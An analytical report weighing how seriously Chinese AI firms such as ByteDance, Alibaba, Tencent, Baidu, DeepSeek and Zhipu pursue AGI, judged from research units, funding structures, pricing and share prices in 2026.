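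Alibaba is less open than it used to sound. In the 2025 speech Wu promised that Qwen would be the "Android" of the AI era, and said that Alibaba had already published more than 300 open models. In February 2026 the company released a 397-billion-parameter model with open weights (The Decoder, *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*). But it kept the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, private and promised only smaller open versions. Outside developers pay to use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's cloud. This is a sensible way to run a cloud business, because the free models attract developers and the best one earns money from them. It seems to be working. In October Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, carried an estimate from the research firm IDC that Alibaba had 46.6 per cent of the Chinese market for language models sold as a cloud service.

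Bloomberg describes AGI as Alibaba's primary goal. But the company's 380-billion-yuan investment plan would also make sense for an ordinary cloud business, as would its chip-design unit, T-Head, and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. After the 2025 conference, the consultancy Forrester noted that ASI might be a distant goal but that Alibaba's approach to the cloud was practical. A programme devoted to Wu's third stage, with its own researchers and chips and no obligation to produce anything for the cloud, would be better evidence of commitment, but Wu did not announce one.

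### ByteDance

ByteDance does have something like such a programme in Seed, its AI research group. Seed dates from 2023 and reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, and its founder, Zhang Yiming (United Daily News, 2026). It has about 1,000 researchers and engineers under Wu Yonghui, whom Zhang hired from Google DeepMind in 2025, according to ITHome's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似 Meta Muse 的 AI 助手*, an account of a Bloomberg report from November 2026. Seed's staff have a separate share scheme from the rest of the company.

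In early 2025 Seed set up a long-term research unit called Seed Edge and exempted it from the performance reviews and quarterly objectives that apply to other ByteDance employees. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at Seed, said in a talk on 3 December 2026 that the purpose was to protect long-term exploration. (Post-training is the later part of training, which shapes how a model reasons and behaves.) Deng and Zhang call the talk the first systematic public account of Seed's thinking by one of its managers (*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, 2026).

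In October 2025, for example, Seed Edge researchers released Ouro, a family of four small open models that pass information through the same layers several times. An ordinary language model uses each layer once for each token it produces. Reusing layers lets the model do more computation without more parameters, which saves memory and lets it reason internally before writing anything. Small experimental models like these do little for an advertising business. According to Deng and Zhang, reports appeared almost a year after Ouro's release that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design.

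Seed has also published EdgeBench, which tests how well agents learn from realistic environments over very long tasks. This is close to the self-learning that Wu put in the final stage of Alibaba's route and described as essential for ASI. ByteDance has people working on this problem and has told at least some of its researchers not to worry about quarterly results, which is better evidence of commitment than anything in Wu's speech. But Zhu Wenjia gave no staff numbers or computing budget for Seed Edge, and the commitment could be small, since a protected team of twenty people would cost ByteDance almost nothing.

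ByteDance's work on proteins and batteries can be explained without a belief in AGI. Its protein model Protenix outperforms Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 on one benchmark, its battery software helped the carmaker BYD develop a fast-charging cell, and its former drug-discovery team is now a separate company with four preclinical drug programmes. Zhu Wenjia presented all this as part of the search for the next generation of AI, but ByteDance started its scientific research around 2020, well before ChatGPT.

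#### Giving up a shortcut

ByteDance's commitment not to use distillation may require a greater sacrifice. Zhang Yiming told Seed staff in July 2026 that the company would not rely on distillation even if that temporarily left it behind its competitors. Zhu Wenjia explained the decision in the December talk, which ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) reproduces in full.

Zhu Wenjia argues that distillation will stop working because, as models do more of their reasoning internally, the written reasoning that a competitor can copy will become stranger and less useful. Zhu's more important point is that distillation makes it harder for engineers to learn from their own work. If they add several trillion tokens of another model's high-quality output in post-training, the results improve quickly, but nobody can tell any longer whether the earlier stage of training was good or bad. The team catches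 up for a few months but doesn't gain the experience it would need to get ahead.

Giving up distillation makes more sense for a company that wants to reach what Zhu Wenjia calls the upper limit of intelligence than for one that only needs a good chatbot soon. But ByteDance may have other motives. It has large businesses abroad, where copying American models might bring legal trouble, and if distillation is losing its value, the company loses less by giving it up. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether every team follows the policy.

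Zhu Wenjia also said that ByteDance had not bought stakes in other developers of general models because it wanted to concentrate its resources on larger training runs. Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, both back Moonshot. Not investing saves ByteDance money, but it leaves the company without a hedge if Seed fails.

Zhu Wenjia said that the next base model from ByteDance's Seed team would be larger, because small models handle everyday tasks well but are limited on rare and difficult ones. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) covered one reported plan, and the *Financial Times* has mentioned up to 10 trillion parameters. Most people who use a free chatbot have everyday tasks, so a company that served only them would have little reason to build such an expensive model, although one that also wanted to sell coding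 agents to businesses might.

#### Where Seed stands

Seed has not yet produced a language model that ranks among the world's best. Its last major model, Seed 2.1, came out in June 2026, and the company reported the highest score on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work (Yang, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). But when ITHome highlighted Chinese models from the Arena rankings in late November, it included none from ByteDance, and Zhu Wenjia openly described the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic as large.

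Data seems to be a large part of the problem. Zhu Wenjia cited an industry guess that the leading American laboratories train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half are synthetic, or written by other models. A laboratory might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion good ones. Bloomberg reported that Zhang Yiming told staff Seed's data was several orders of magnitude smaller than its American rivals'. Taken literally, that would leave Seed with at most two trillion tokens, implausibly few for a serious model today, so the guess Zhu cited is easier to believe.

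Synthetic data makes it even harder to tell how much of a platform company's computing goes to research. Producing it uses inference, the same kind of computing as answering customers. Even if ByteDance published separate figures for training and inference, the inference figure would include some research.

Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had more monthly users in September than any other app in China built around AI, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Tian (2026) in *小K快评*. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* reports that a smartphone version can order a car to the office on a spoken request. ByteDance also leads in video generation, where its own short-video apps give it a lot of training data. Its main language models are not open-weight, but in 2025 it released an open series, Seed-OSS, pre-trained on Chinese chips.

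Zhu Wenjia's audience in December was mostly prize-winning doctoral students, and a talk about courage, belief and the upper limit of intelligence is a good way to recruit them. It ended with "Because it is there", the climber George Mallory's reason for attempting Everest. But Zhu also said, in remarks that are harder to dismiss as salesmanship, that ByteDance was not sure it could become a world leader and might suffer badly if its own research fell behind.

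### Tencent

Tencent has spent 2026 rebuilding its Hunyuan models. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the company's AI platform development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026). Tencent released Hunyuan 3.0 in April, a preview of its successor, Hy4, in August and the full version on 4 November. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as the previous model, and uses about 49 billion of them for each token. Unlike the April model, it can also interpret images and operate desktop software.

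Tencent has progressed quickly from a weak position. Its August preview ranked only 23rd on a public list for web development, but by late November Tencent was among the Chinese companies that ITHome selected from the Arena rankings. In Tencent's own tests, Hy4 beat recent models from Zhipu and DeepSeek and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 as an open model and promised to publish the weights within days.

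United Daily News' *騰訊混元發布新一代大語言模式Hy4* reports that Tencent's Hunyuan team said a large gap separated Hy4 from the best closed models, and that it would keep expanding pre-training and post-training to narrow it. Tencent listed weaknesses including research-level mathematics, very long coding tasks and model self-improvement. Listing self-improvement suggests that Tencent at least measures whether its models can help to build better models, which a company interested only in office software would not obviously need to do.

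The rest of the launch focused on uses at work. Abdullahi's *Tencent Launches Hy4 AI Model With Vision and Computer-Use Capabilities* describes how Tencent trained Hy4 alongside its own business units. Tencent worked with its games division to adapt the model to three widely used game engines. For finance, 213 professionals helped to evaluate 579 tasks, on which Hy4 scored 3.04 and DeepSeek's model scored 2.97. This suggests that Tencent wants a model its own staff and customers will use, and that it pursues more general capability as a means to that.

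Hiring Yao is weak evidence of Tencent's commitment to general AI for the same reason. Any large company that had fallen behind in language models would have wanted someone from OpenAI, though such a person may well care about AGI, and Tencent must have known that. A separate research group under Yao, free of product deadlines, would be stronger evidence.

Tencent has also arranged its business so that it doesn't need to reach AGI first. Its WorkBuddy assistant handled more than 9 billion task requests between March and late October, according to Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026). Its TokenHub service gives customers access to both Tencent's models and other developers', and it holds stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot. If one of those two companies reached AGI first, Tencent, unlike ByteDance, would own part of it and could perhaps sell access to the result.

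Tencent kept spending on chips and data centres even though its market value fell by about 35 per cent in the ten months before Hy4 appeared, as investors increasingly questioned whether the spending would pay off. Investors had rewarded Wu for promising to spend in pursuit of ASI, so Tencent's AI investments have arguably cost it more than Wu's speech cost Alibaba. This shows that Tencent's managers believe strongly in AI, but not whether they believe in AGI or in a very large market for WorkBuddy.

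### Baidu

Robin Li, Baidu's founder, was the best-known sceptic among the heads of these companies. The debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 quotes him as saying that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Baidu had a chatbot ready within months of ChatGPT's release, so Li was interested in language models despite his doubts about AGI.

In 2026 Li shifted to talking mostly about how companies use AI. According to Sina's *百度创始人李彦宏提出DAA新指标，为何说智能体将成AI时代新主角？* (2026), Li said at Baidu's developer conference that the industry had moved on from comparing models to using agents, and proposed measuring success by the number of agents active each day. In November Li compared AI to the electric motor. Factories gained little when owners only replaced the old engine with an electric one, and much more once they redesigned the building around it. Li thinks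 AI has not yet brought the expected economic benefits because companies still need a similar redesign. Baidu offers itself as an example. Xinhua (2026) reports that the number of agents active in the company each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and that they now complete over a million tasks a week.

Li expects AI to change work greatly, even though his view of AI sounds modest beside Wu's superintelligence. He thinks jobs will eventually converge into two broad kinds: "builders", who create new things, and "sellers", who deal with other people and earn their trust. AI that allowed this would take over most of what office workers do, and might well achieve Wu's stated purpose for AGI, the removal of 80 per cent of routine work. Some of the apparent disagreement between Alibaba and Baidu may therefore be about what to call the same technology.

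Li's position on research has moved slightly, or at least its wording has. According to etnet's *百度發布兩款文心應用模型* (2026), Li also said on the day of the factory comparison that large models were developing along two paths, one raising the upper limit of intelligence (智能上限) and the other leading to industrial applications. Zhu Wenjia used the same Chinese phrase three weeks later for ByteDance's goal. Li gave the two paths equal weight, saying that Baidu would keep investing in a more advanced foundation model and would optimise its models for industrial applications. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that within a week of the factory comparison, Li stressed the urgency of commercial returns at a business summit.

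Baidu's products are consistent with what Li said. The main language model at the November event was a preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active at a time. Baidu described the model's scores as competitive, but no Baidu model appeared in ITHome's selection from Arena later that month. The other two new models were for specific uses, one for fast reasoning and one for facial expressions on the digital presenters that Baidu sells to businesses. Outside companies can use both through Baidu's cloud platform.

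Baidu also opened a marketplace where customers can compare and buy access to models from many suppliers, and it checks that the models are genuine. After a month the marketplace was handling over 700 billion tokens a day, a small fraction of one per cent of China's total. Like Tencent's TokenHub, it can make money whichever developer has the best model. Baidu also designs its own AI chips, and Li expects their long-term growth to come mainly from inference. Some of that inference could be for research, such as generating synthetic data, but Li attributed the growth to the increasing use of agents.

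### Comparing the evidence

Alibaba uses the most ambitious language of the four companies, since Wu named superintelligence as the goal and described how to get there. Ranking them by strength of evidence gives a different order.

| Company | Stated aim | Conduct that best supports an AGI aim | Ordinary explanation | Latest main language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | AGI and the "upper limit" of intelligence | Seed Edge, which has no performance targets; no distillation | Recruitment; legal caution abroad | Seed 2.1, closed; not top-ranked |
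| Alibaba | AGI, then ASI | Very large investment; a flagship near the frontier | Demand for its cloud | Qwen4-Max, closed; among China's leaders |
| Tencent | Closing the gap to the best models | Rapid rebuilding of Hunyuan despite a falling share price | Office tools, games and cloud services | Hy4, weights promised; among China's leaders |
| Baidu | Useful agents, with continued frontier research | A promised next foundation model | Cloud services and agents | ERNIE 5.5 Flash, preview; not top-ranked |

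ByteDance ranks first because it has done things that a company interested only in its existing products would have had less reason to do. The evidence is still only moderate, and knowing what share of the company's chips goes to Seed Edge could make it much stronger or much weaker. The evidence for Alibaba is Wu's statements, plus investments that its cloud business would explain anyway. There is good evidence that Tencent is making a determined effort to catch up in AI, but very little about AGI in particular. Baidu's statements and actions both favour applications.

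ByteDance shows the strongest evidence of wanting AGI, but Alibaba is closer to the frontier. Zhang Yiming has told staff that ByteDance will need until at least 2029 or 2030 to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba may not need a special commitment to AGI to keep moving towards it. Wu expects better coding to lead towards AGI, and cloud customers are paying for coding. If Wu is right, a company could get most of the way to AGI by selling better agents each year. Commitment would matter more if the last part of the route needed long research that no customer would pay for, and ByteDance is the only one of the four that has visibly set people aside for such research.

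## DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

The specialist developers have no e-commerce or games business to fund their research, so the terms on which they raise money largely determine how long they can work on something that nobody will buy yet. DeepSeek's founder has raised about $23 billion in 2026, including some of his own money, while keeping firm control of the company. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their shares have since fallen to about a tenth of their peak prices. Moonshot is still private but is preparing to list.

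### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

On 20 May 2026, Liang Wenfeng met online for about four hours with prospective DeepSeek investors. On the night of 22 July, a PDF of a purported transcript spread across Chinese social media. The business site Huxiu published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), warning that speech-recognition software had transcribed the meeting, AI had tidied up the result, and the speakers were not marked. Huxiu had no recording to check it against. Feng (2026) noted in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that DeepSeek did not confirm the document.

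Some of the transcription errors affect the meaning. In an English version, Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level", and a note describes Miles as DeepSeek's own training software. The question makes more sense if the investor meant Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. If so, Liang was fairly sure of matching Opus but would not promise to match Mythos. Any name or number in the transcript could be wrong in the same way.

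The general message is much better supported. A month before the leak, a source told the *South China Morning Post* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at the May meeting and had said DeepSeek had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Liang's earlier interviews are consistent with this. In DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said his hedge fund had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because large models had no direct connection with finance. A fund that only wanted better trading software would not have needed a separate company.

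#### Restraint as a strategy

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees never planned to get rich or to list the company. He calls its approach "restraint" and argues that AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and that anyone who tried to keep all of that would fail. He says DeepSeek should therefore settle for a modest share and concentrate on raising its chances of achieving AGI.

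*梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary on the news portal Ifeng, reports that DeepSeek does not want to build a "super-app" and treats video generation and 3D as side issues. Liang also thinks that world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. When DeepSeek's user numbers surged in early 2025, the company tried to serve the new users well but did not compete with ByteDance to keep them. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, it even considered closing its consumer products.

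#### The route to AGI

Liang describes AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. After that comes continual learning, then AI that develops its own next version, and finally embodied intelligence, meaning robots. He calls this a "gradual singularity". He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

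Continual learning is the step Liang cares about most. A new employee picks up a company's habits, customers and unwritten rules over months of work. Today's models start each task afresh, so somebody has to supply that background every time, and Liang considers supplying it almost impossible. He thinks this is why AI cannot yet really replace employees. He also thinks a model that kept learning on the job could do much more of DeepSeek's research, and that general intelligence would then follow easily. He describes the alternative, building general intelligence by hand from enormous amounts of labelled data, as tiring and poor value for the effort.

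Liang puts robots last for the same reason. He thinks people ultimately need labour more than another computer screen, so AI will have to act in the physical world. But he expects self-improving AI to solve much of that problem.

This is close to the route that Eddie Wu set out for Alibaba, which also ends with AI improving itself, but Liang is franker about the unsolved step in the middle. He says that nobody has found a method of continual learning that works. DeepSeek has several promising ideas but has not made any of them work yet. Investors asked twice when the breakthrough would come, and in Momentum Works' version Liang gave no date either time. Elsewhere he says that a model without continual learning would not deserve to be called the next generation, but he does not say when DeepSeek will have a model that can do it.

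Liang also sets a fairly high bar for AGI. According to a longer digest, Ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones in 2026 but said this would not yet be AGI. DeepSeek could therefore match the American models of mid-2026 and still, by Liang's standard, have most of the steps to AGI ahead of it.

#### What DeepSeek does with its people and prices

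An investor asked Liang how he divided researchers between continual learning, which might never work, and coding agents, which probably would. Liang replied that he didn't need to divide them, because exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, so many people can think about it without anyone doing it full-time. He compared this kind of research to a lucky dip. DeepSeek tries to keep assigned projects to half of each employee's working time, and employees choose what to do with the rest.

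This is more generous than ByteDance's Seed Edge, which gives similar freedom only to a protected unit. But Liang also says about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because he thinks progress in AI at this stage comes down to that work. If the proportion in the transcript is right, DeepSeek was spending much of its best researchers' time in May 2026 on catching up with American models by ordinary means. That work may be necessary for AGI, but any company selling a coding agent would do it too.

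DeepSeek's prices are a better test of what it will give up. Liang says it charges enough to recover the cost of a server in ten months. He also believes doubling the price would hardly reduce use and would almost double revenue. DeepSeek first set a high price for its latest model because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter of that, and staff cheered in the company's group chat. At least the cut is public knowledge. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent.

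If Liang is right about demand, DeepSeek is sacrificing nearly half of the revenue it could earn. Even so, a server that pays for itself in ten months and runs for three years earns back its price more than three times over, provided that prices hold. One person at the meeting said this was too much profit, and Liang agreed that there was room for further cuts. The low price also protects DeepSeek's own sales because, according to Huxiu's summary, it leaves other companies unable to make money by running DeepSeek's open models themselves.

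DeepSeek's low prices suggest that it is not trying to earn as much as possible this year. They don't show that it is working on AGI, since a company that only wanted to become the standard supplier of cheap AI might set the same prices. Its refusal to pursue the consumer market is better evidence of work on AGI, because DeepSeek had tens of millions of users in early 2025 and largely ignored the chance to build a business around them.

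### DeepSeek's first funding round

For most of its history, DeepSeek depended on High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and turned outside investors away. It opened to outside investors in 2026 to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to Reuters reporting in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026).

Liang secured his control of DeepSeek before taking outside investment. In late April, three days after the V4 preview appeared, company records showed that his direct holding had risen from 1 to 34 per cent. Including his indirect holdings, he controlled about 84.3 per cent (Chen Weiting, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*).

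The round closed in June and raised more than 50 billion yuan. Most investors put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang instead of buying shares in DeepSeek directly. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, as Reuters, citing The Information, reported in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought its stake directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

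Liang was also the largest investor, putting in 20 billion yuan of his own money, twice as much as Tencent and four times as much as the battery maker CATL, according to Sinocism (2026). His investment is why raising so much hardly diluted his stake, which was still 81.65 per cent just before the next round. He also committed a large part of his fortune to the company's plans, although the second round soon valued the shares he had bought at least a fifth higher.

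DeepSeek never announced the funding round. Some of the best public evidence for it is a required stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. Korrun had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan. Jiang's source put the value at about 400 billion, but the two figures may not be comparable because Korrun did not specify in the filing exactly what kind of shares the fund bought.

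The national fund's vote attracted attention because no other outside investor had one. But the fund invested only 1 billion yuan, for roughly 0.25% of the company, and it cannot outvote Liang. It may still receive information that other investors don't, and DeepSeek would be unwise to ignore a body that represents central government policy.

### The second round and the state's share

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks. In late July it told some investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had said in May (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). It later resumed the talks and raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

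DeepSeek's funding round reached its final total of 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in October. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news site, gives the details in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), its account of a report by The Information. DeepSeek wanted more money partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of talks. It also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

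| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| From Liang | 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
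| State investors' share of the money | 2 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Outside investors with votes | The national AI fund | Few besides the national AI fund |

State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 per cent in the first. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes powerful state-backed institutions joining the second round. All the investors in that round together bought only about 17 per cent of the company, so the state investors' holdings from both rounds come to just under 5 per cent.

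Company records support these figures fairly well. In November DeepSeek registered a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan as a new shareholder with 17.3 per cent of the company (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)). The filing does not give the sum raised, but Tencent holds 9.5653 per cent of the partnership. If that share cost 10 billion yuan, the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion, 1 billion less than the reported total. The national AI fund reportedly put in another 1 billion, which would account for the difference if it again invested directly.

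The records also list China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, each with about 7.7 per cent of the partnership. Together, these two state-controlled companies therefore supplied around 15 per cent of the round. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and China Life also invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan each, so a total of 27 per cent is plausible. The earlier figure of 2 per cent is the national fund's 1 billion yuan out of about 51 billion.

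Liang gave up very little control in return. He owns 99 per cent of the company that manages the new partnership, and his total stake in DeepSeek is still about 67 per cent (ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026)). World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東* reports that investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information, and that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure. State backing evidently did not by itself get investors special terms.

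### How free is DeepSeek to pursue research?

Liang's investors cannot vote him out, so they cannot make him drop continual learning for a commercial product. The five-year lock-up also prevents anyone who invested in June 2026 from leaving until mid-2031, later than any reading of "by 2030". DeepSeek should also have enough money to continue the research. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang said in May that annual recurring revenue of $1 billion would cover all DeepSeek's costs, including research. In July The Information put its annualised revenue at nearly $500 million. With the $23 billion from its two rounds, DeepSeek could continue at its old scale for decades, but it clearly intends to spend much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than four times as much.

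The protection is incomplete because the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai, perhaps in early 2027. An investor at the May meeting asked how Liang would balance pure AGI research against the capital markets. "We want it all," he replied, in Momentum Works' translation. He added that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put everything into selling access to its models, which would be enough to support a listed company. This should reassure shareholders, but it also shows that Liang has considered that DeepSeek might not reach AGI.

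Liang's control of DeepSeek also does not show what he will do with it. It would let him ignore investors who wanted AGI as easily as those who want quick profits. DeepSeek's commitment to AGI therefore depends on whether Liang means what he says and whether his aims change.

DeepSeek's promise to put research before revenue now looks like weaker evidence of commitment, because investors competed to get in despite it. The second round more than doubled in size after Liang's remarks had been read across China's AI industry. A founder who cared only about money would have had good reason to make the same promise. The best reasons to believe Liang are still that DeepSeek refused outside capital and an easy consumer business before the fundraising.

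The new investors may also influence DeepSeek without votes. They include two telecom operators, several phone and appliance makers, a carmaker, the memory-chip company CXMT and SMIC, which manufactures chips for other firms. World Journal reports that most of the industrial investors hope to use DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses. DeepSeek may need their chips, networks and business, and could find it awkward to refuse if one of them wants a specialized model for its own products.

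The government needs a vote even less, because it can regulate the companies directly. In September Chinese regulators reportedly opened an investigation into data security at DeepSeek and Moonshot, after Anthropic accused both of routing sensitive data through its models (The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*). DeepSeek has also had to register its open-source releases and overseas use with the authorities. If officials decided that it should stop publishing its best models, Liang's 67 per cent would not help him much. For now they seem content to let him choose his own research. Liang said in May that "the government won't give me a single cent", and state bodies have since provided money only as an investment on which they expect a return.

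### Zhipu

Zhipu began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where its co-founder Tang Jie is still a professor. The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, ahead of all its Chinese rivals, and MiniMax followed a day later. Chinese authorities were speeding up listings of AI and chip companies at the time, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). Bloomberg, cited by Semafor, described Zhipu as caring less about profitability than about proliferation.

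That reason for losing money differs from Liang's. A company can put off profits to pay for research that may lead to AGI, or to win as many customers as possible before its rivals do, and its accounts will look the same either way. Zhipu's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about HK$551 million, more than five times as much as a year earlier, and it lost HK$1.17 billion, more than twice its revenue. These figures come from an article on a German stock-market site, *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), so they deserve some caution.

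In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, mainly for computing power and its next generation of models. That would cover about eight years of losses at the second quarter's rate, so Zhipu, like DeepSeek, must be planning to spend far more. Its stated use of the money is what one would expect of a company trying to stay near the frontier, but also of one with a popular coding model and too few chips to serve it.

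Zhipu released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, and said that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Tang used the occasion to dispute how long China would need to catch up. Formosa Deportiva's *El multimillonario chino de la IA, Yan Junjie*, which draws on estimates by Forbes, notes that Zhipu has made this progress despite being on an American trade blacklist since 2025. Zhipu, like DeepSeek, publishes the weights of many of its models. In the transcript Liang, a competitor, complains that Zhipu's openness feels forced whereas DeepSeek's is sincere, though the models are free to download whatever the motive.

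The evidence is strongest that Zhipu aims for wide use and better coding models. Coding could be a route to AGI if it leads to AI that does AI research, as Wu and Liang both expect. But Zhipu has done little in public that only a belief in AGI would explain. It has made no sacrifice comparable to Liang's early refusal of investors or ByteDance's refusal to use distillation.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

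Moonshot's aim is clearer, because Yang Zhilin has openly named AGI as the goal. Its models are at least consistent with that. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and described it as the largest openly available model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro followed in November. Training models this large and giving away the weights is expensive if the goal is only to run a chatbot business, but it is also an effective way for a small company to win developers from Alibaba and OpenAI.

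Private investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion in June. By the autumn its valuation was $35 billion, and it was seeking a valuation of $50 billion in a last round before listing (City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*). Moonshot has no hedge-fund money behind it, and Yang has no publicly known arrangement like Liang's partnerships. If Moonshot lists in 2027, its commitment to general AI will depend more on what outside shareholders will tolerate.

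MiniMax has had a harder year. It raised $619 million when it listed and earns most of its revenue outside China. It released M2.5 in February and M3 in June, promoting both for coding and agentic work. In the summer, an analyst at 86Research said that MiniMax seemed to have stalled while Zhipu closed the gap with the world's best models. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, a better and much cheaper model, in October, but its shares did not rise. The case that MiniMax has a long-term AGI programme is weaker than for the other three, because its releases closely follow the market for coding agents and it has much less money for anything else.

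### The fall in Zhipu and MiniMax shares

MiniMax shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March, and Zhipu shares peaked at HK$2,980 in June. Zhipu rose 33 per cent in one day that month after JPMorgan raised its price target. By October MiniMax was trading below its listing price and Zhipu had fallen 81 per cent from its high, a combined loss of about $150 billion (Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*). In late November City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* put both at roughly a tenth of their previous highs. Zhipu closed at HK$379.20 on 1 December, which was closer to an eighth of its June peak.

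Competition explains much of this. Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 26 per cent on the day Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash hurt both companies in September. American developers have also cut their prices. Investors expect to be able to buy shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot soon as well. In January, early shareholders in Zhipu and MiniMax will be free to sell many more of their shares.

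The peak share prices were unreliable signals because so few shares were available. Only about 13.5 per cent of Zhipu's shares could be freely traded in July, according to *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026), so a modest number of eager buyers could push the price very high. The later fall is therefore poor evidence that investors have changed their minds about AGI, since they may never have had a considered opinion about it.

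### What public shareholders reward

Public shareholders can help a company pursue AGI by making its research cheap to fund. To raise $5 billion by selling new shares at the June peak, Zhipu would have needed to sell about 13 million, or roughly 3 per cent of the company. At the price on 1 December, it would need to sell about 103 million, more than a fifth of the company. A high share price makes it easier for a developer that has to buy its own chips to add computing power, and Zhipu has lost most of that advantage.

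Shareholders have also rewarded progress. Zhipu's shares rose 30 per cent when it released GLM-5 in February (Ubiratã Online's *Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks*), which gave its managers a strong reason to produce a better model quickly. JPMorgan's analysts argue that the most capable developers will break even sooner, and expect AI models to become profitable around 2028. If they are right, approaching the frontier can also serve a company's shareholders.

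This works best for research with visible results. A coding score can improve within months, and investors can compare it with a rival's on the day of release. Continual learning might take years of work and show no results until it suddenly succeeded. A manager whose company's share price has fallen by nine-tenths will find such work hard to defend at a results meeting, especially if the same researchers could be making the current model cheaper. The latest Zhipu and MiniMax releases that Mint discusses are both low-cost "Flash" versions. Cheaper models leave more computing power for experiments, as Liang points out, unless the company uses all of it to serve more customers.

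A falling share price can also drive away researchers, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the one thing he could not compromise on, and that the new funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. His control would stop shareholders from dismissing him, but once DeepSeek lists, engineers could still leave for ByteDance if a fall in the share price made their options worthless.

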